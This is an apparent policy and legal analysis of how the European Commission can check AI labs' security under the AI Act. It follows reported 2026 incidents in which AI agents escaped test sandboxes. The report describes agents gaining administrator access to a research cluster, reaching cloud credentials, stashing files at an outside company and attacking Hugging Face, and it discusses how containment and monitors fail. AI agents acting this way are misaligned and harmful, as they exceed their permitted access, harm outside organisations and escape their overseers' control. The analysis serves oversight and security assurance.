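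Anthropic's failure was simpler, because it and its supplier had relied on the same assumption without testing it. Someone should have tried to open a public web page from inside the test environment before the first run, which takes about a minute. Anthropic accepts that careful validation of every path to the internet would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

Improving models' behaviour only partly solves the problem. Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of one of the cases. The newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, but still at what the company called "concerning rates". OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results measure the models' behaviour. The sandbox is meant to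 contain models when they misbehave anyway, so it needs to be tested separately.

### OpenAI's account as security assurance

OpenAI's technical report and accompanying post are detailed enough to check against the five parts of assurance: a claim, criteria, evidence, an assessor and a degree of confidence.

OpenAI states that it has built its new controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service does not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks. A tester could test this claim by taking control of one service, with the company's help, and seeing what else can be reached from it.

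OpenAI describes its controls and reports that it red-teamed its research environments during the pause in training, but its post gives no results. It does claim that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used hindsight from that incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so they would be expected to catch it. Their performance against an attack their designers had not studied would be better evidence.

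OpenAI has mostly assessed the repairs itself. METR and Redwood Research did not examine them. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the work. The company describes the committee's oversight as independent, but although the committee can challenge managers, it isn't an independent external reviewer in the Code's sense. OpenAI also claims in its post that the controls now work, without stating how confident it is.

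An outsider can therefore conclude with great confidence that the old containment failed and that OpenAI took too long to notice. An outsider can also reasonably believe that containment is now better, since the company removed the shared service from the environment and had strong reasons to avoid a second embarrassment. The account provides no basis for judging whether ten professionals with several months and EUR 1 million could break in.

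### What the cases leave open about stolen weights

Anthropic states that no model copied itself to an outside system in the three cases it first disclosed, and that the evaluations ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. If that separation is real, the cases provide very little evidence of how well the company protects its weights, because a thief would have to attack other systems, which have other defences.

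OpenAI's case is more relevant to the question. On 19 July, its agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached credentials for the company's cloud services. OpenAI's post reports no theft of weights, but this would be evidence of good protection only if the agents had tried to take them, and they were mainly trying to pass an evaluation. The post doesn't make clear how many further barriers stood between that cluster and the stored weights. OpenAI has since tightened access to the weights, which suggests that it saw room for improvement.

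During the incident, small files could evidently leave the agents' environment without anyone stopping them. Between 9 and 13 July, the agents stored credentials and other files in an account at an outside company, and OpenAI did not respond until 19 July. A file as large as a model's weights might well have drawn attention, and OpenAI has since added alarms triggered by the volume of outgoing data.

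OpenAI also had some difficulty accounting for every copy of the model family at the centre of the incident. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family and locking its weights. They then found another saved version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. This may have been only a labelling mistake, but an assessor with access to OpenAI's register of unreleased weights should check whether the register included that version on 23 July.

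## What the Commission can check for itself

Customers and researchers had to rely on OpenAI's own account of most of its repairs, but the European Commission can check such claims itself. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers, examine their models, require changes and impose fines. The AI Office does most of this work.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55. It can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline.

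This power makes up for much of what the Model Report leaves out. A provider need not include any security test results in that report, but the Commission can ask for them, including reports by the provider's own testers. It can also ask for the register of unreleased weights, the log of help given to a red team, or the reasons for not commissioning an outside review. Providers that haven't signed the Code must also answer these requests.

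Officials still have to know what to ask for, and they see only what the company has recorded or is willing to write down. But Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. If a provider says that every copy of its weights is on the register, and a thief later steals one that wasn't, the Commission could pursue the false answer as well as the poor security.

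### Evaluations

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. The Office can do this to check a provider's compliance if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission.

Before August, the Commission depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had offered access while Anthropic was still under pressure to share Claude Mythos. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic had agreed in June, after the EU had sought access for months.

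The Act mentions only access through software interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. The Commission can request:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs;
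- every level of access that the provider's employees have.

The provider may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Each Commission decision sets a deadline for granting access, but the regulation sets no minimum length for the evaluation, so it could last only two weeks.

### Does evaluating a model include the company's security?

The Act lets the Commission evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A provider could argue that its login system, staff and buildings are not part of the model, and that the Commission may therefore test what the model does but not how well the company guards it.

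The purpose of the power supports a broader reading, in which an evaluation can cover how the model is protected. The AI Office may evaluate a model to assess whether the provider complies with its obligations, which include protecting the model and its physical infrastructure. An evaluation that could never examine that protection would be useless for checking this duty. The implementing regulation's reference to hosting infrastructure also supports the broader reading, although an implementing regulation can't give the Commission powers that the Act doesn't.

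The broader reading is probably right for systems that store or run the model. A Commission expert with an ordinary engineer's account could list the files it can open and check whether the model's weights are among them. This resembles a red-team exercise that starts inside the network.

It is less clear that the expert could also attack the systems. "Access" normally means that the owner lets somebody in, whereas a red team exploits flaws to reach systems it has not been let into. The help desk, email and staff laptops are also outside the hosting infrastructure, though a thief might well start there. Because the Commission must request access and give reasons, the provider's security team will know that an evaluation is coming.

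| Security question | Most useful power | What officials could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the route to the weights? | Request for test reports | Tests that the provider didn't record |
| Can an engineer's account open the weights? | Evaluation with employee-level access | Routes that start outside the hosting infrastructure |
| Does the register list every copy? | Request for the register, then a comparison with the servers | Copies on servers that nobody mentioned |
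| Would the security team notice a theft? | Request for alerts and reports from earlier exercises | How staff react when they expect nothing |
| Could an intruder walk into the data centre? | Request for reports of physical tests | Anything the provider's testers overlooked |

### No power to inspect buildings

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation gives officials a right to enter a model provider's premises. Article 94 of the Act gives these providers certain procedural rights from the EU's general law on product inspections, but the Act doesn't apply that law's inspection powers to their models.

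Products are a partial exception. In its original form, Article 75 gave the AI Office the powers of a product inspector, including on-site inspections, over an AI system, such as a chatbot, whose provider also developed the underlying model. But these powers are for checking whether the system complies with the rules for AI systems, so using them to examine how a company stores its model weights would be legally doubtful.

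The Commission has a much stronger power over large online platforms. Under Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, its officials can enter a platform's premises, copy records, seal rooms, question staff, and demand explanations of its computer systems and algorithms. If the platform resists, national authorities must help, using the police if necessary.

To check physical protection, the Commission must rely on documents, camera footage and any visit the provider agrees to. It cannot arrive unannounced to look for servers missing from the register or ask an engineer how people really get into the secure area.

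An inspection power would have limited reach, though. EU officials can't force entry to data centres in the United States, where the leading American providers keep much of their infrastructure. Remote access under threat of a fine may be more useful against these companies than a right to enter their offices in Dublin. The lack of an inspection power matters more for Mistral, which is French, and for data centres in Europe that host American models.

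### How evaluations could expose the weights

A thief could steal any account that can open the weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 employees have such accounts and each account has a 0.5% chance per year of being stolen, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is stolen is then 9.5% a year. If ten outside experts receive equivalent accounts for the whole year, the chance rises to 14%. If they have the accounts for only one month, it rises to 9.9%.

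The Commission should therefore keep its access short and ask for the weights only when more limited access wouldn't be enough. Experts could also work on the provider's machines, which would let them examine the weights without taking a copy. This restriction wouldn't usually impede an evaluation, so the provider could insist on it.

The rule on logs is harder to reconcile with good security. The Commission can require a provider to disable logging that could track an evaluation, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported this because a provider that watched the tests could adapt its model's behaviour to them. That concern is reasonable when officials are testing a model, but security teams also use logs to detect intruders. With that logging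 disabled, someone who stole an expert's password during the evaluation might go undetected.

The words "to the extent necessary" allow the Commission to have the provider stop recording the experts' prompts but leave on the alarms for large outgoing transfers. In a security evaluation, the Commission should probably leave all the logs on, because it needs to find out, among other things, whether they would catch an intruder.

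The Commission's files are another target. An intelligence service that obtained several providers' answers could learn where the whole industry is weak. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to assess whether that person has, or can use, proper information security arrangements, but the regulation sets no minimum level. A provider that protects its weights against criminal syndicates may therefore have to give access to an expert who lacks that protection, such as a professor working on a university laptop.

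### The independence of the experts

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, so a security firm that tested a provider's network in the spring could, in principle, evaluate the same provider for the Commission in the autumn.

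Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that focuses on large-scale risks from technology, considered these criteria weak. The European Medicines Agency checks whether experts worked in the drug industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks for interests from the past five. He also pointed out that the draft didn't mention research funding or computing access. For instance, the criteria don't clearly cover the free use of OpenAI's models that METR's reviewers accepted.

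The adopted regulation requires a declaration of interest, which Uuk had found missing from the draft. The Commission can also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. Stricter rules would have made experts harder to find, because few people know how to attack an AI company and many of them have worked for one. Uuk proposed letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028.

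Competence could be a bigger problem for security work, because the Act requires these experts to have expertise in AI. A skilled network penetration tester who has never worked with AI might not qualify, even though the Commission may need someone with those skills to examine a login system.

### Required measures and fines

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It can also request mitigations if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

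Article 93(1)(a) of the AI Act does not cover Article 55, which contains the security duty. Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to complete its documentation straight away, but to order better protection of the weights only after an evaluation has raised serious concerns. Withdrawing the model from the market wouldn't make the stored weights any safer.

A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This may be the most practical route for security. For example, a provider could commit to two outside red-team exercises a year, with the full reports going to the AI Office. This would fix the frequency of testing, which the Code leaves vague. If the provider broke its commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

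In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, such as blocking a model's release, if the evidence points to an infringement at first sight (a prima facie finding). The Commission can use this power only before it opens formal proceedings. Uuk called this limit arbitrary, but it remains in the final text. A provider might also challenge the power itself, since the Act's chapter on these models doesn't mention interim measures.

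Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes EUR 500 million, so a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, it must also send preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

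The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the period, normally up to a limit of ten years, and for a continuing failure the period begins only when the failure ends. A provider would be wise to keep its red-team reports for at least that long, because they may be its best defence.

A daily penalty might get a dangerous weakness fixed faster than one large fine years later. Uuk noted that the Act and the draft both refer to periodic penalties without setting out when the Commission can impose them or how high they can be. The adopted regulation doesn't fill that gap, whereas the Digital Services Act has explicit rules for periodic penalties.

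### The first requests and the planned investigations

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins before its powers began, as Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

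The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without being fined, but not a formal decision demanding the same information. The Commission may be following a similar practice here. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission can send another request if a company doesn't answer the first, and that the company risks a fine if it still doesn't reply.

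Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked about the physical protection of infrastructure, the access that outside evaluators receive, and what developers do with safety and security recommendations from outsiders. The last question is a good one because the Code's assurance clause doesn't expressly require providers to fix the flaws that testers find. The answers could reveal companies that commission reviews and then ignore them.

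Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but she said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic appear only in later reports. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, so it sent them formal requests. Stanciuc dates the requests to October and adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU.

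On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in sandboxes they can't break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. As of 6 December, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

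The Commission would learn little more by opening proceedings, because it can already use all its investigative powers. Opening them would show that it is considering a fine, which could be politically damaging, since President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs in response to a $1 billion fine on Google in July, according to The Next Web.

### The dispute over the research exemption

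All the break-ins happened during tests, and the Act exempts some research and testing. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the question is whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it doesn't, part of the Commission's case could fail.

The companies have a good textual argument that Article 55 never applied to the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

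Weil's legal guidance *Are you a GPAI model provider* also advises that the Act generally doesn't cover a model used only internally, unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects individuals' rights.

Supporters of a wider reading reply that the duties cover a model's whole life, from the large pre-training run onwards. Article 55 refers to systemic risks from the "development" of models as well as their sale and use. Signatories have also accepted a recital in the Code that refers to measures during development, before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

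But this argument can be circular. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, separates the question of whether the Act covers a model from the question of what the provider of a covered model must do before release. The lifecycle rule answers only the second. It works well for a model that eventually goes on sale, but it can't by itself bring a model that never leaves the company under the Act. The Code, which is voluntary, can't widen the Act's scope either.

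Pistillo argues that the Act could also cover internal models through Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. He argues that this can include a system for the company's own staff. If OpenAI's engineers used the research model every day to write code, the Act might cover it, but a model that was only tested in a sandbox would be much harder to include. The Commission's guidelines partly support this reading. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, they treat using a model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service as placing it on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

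Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this exemption by comparison with EU chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and on a small scale. Tens of thousands of agents with a route to the internet would not fit that description well. He admits the comparison is uncertain, however, because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

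The Article 2(8) exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well, even if the escaped agents attack a live company.

The Commission may have a stronger basis for acting under the security duty than under the duty to assess risks. For example, an exempt research model might take over a cluster and find credentials that give access to the stored weights of a model already on sale. The provider must protect the model on sale against insiders, whether the intruder is a person, a released model or an experimental one. The Commission could therefore ask whether those weights were safe from the experiment without having to regulate the experiment itself. OpenAI's agents reached cloud credentials on 19 July, so it would be worth asking what those credentials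 could give access to.

If the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, it leaves a serious security gap. A company's newest model is often its most valuable one to steal, and the company may store it for months before anyone outside can use it. The lifecycle argument can close most of this gap for models that are later released, but if a model is never released, its provider might owe only what it has promised under the Code.

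The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine under Article 101 took effect only on 2 August 2026, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and the cases in Anthropic's own tests. The companies could also argue that a fine for those events would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case about weaknesses that continued after that date, or about misleading answers to its requests.

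### The AI Office's staff

All of this work needs people who can tell a good red-team report from a bad one. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who led drafting of the Code's security chapter warned that the AI Office had too few of them. Their statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They praised the existing staff but said that constant deadlines left nobody with the job of following developments in frontier AI.

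By June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but it was well under half the size the chairs wanted, and its staff also have to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security work after its incidents, more than three times the unit's entire staff.

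If 15 companies fall under the systemic-risk rules, 40 people means fewer than three per company. That is enough to read Model Reports and ask sensible questions, but not to spend three months testing each company's defences, particularly if the number of covered models grows into the hundreds.

The Commission added outside help in June by appointing the scientific panel, whose 60 members have experience in fields such as frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most members work in academia. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the department that contains the AI Office. Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the Code's chairs had recommended.

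The panel has begun to do some of the forward-looking work that the chairs found missing. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and self-improving AI. But its members serve part-time alongside other jobs, so they can't replace a permanent team. The Commission can also hire independent experts for individual evaluations, which is probably its best option for security. Giving 15 companies one level 2 audit each would cost at least $15 million at the price Brundage and colleagues estimated.
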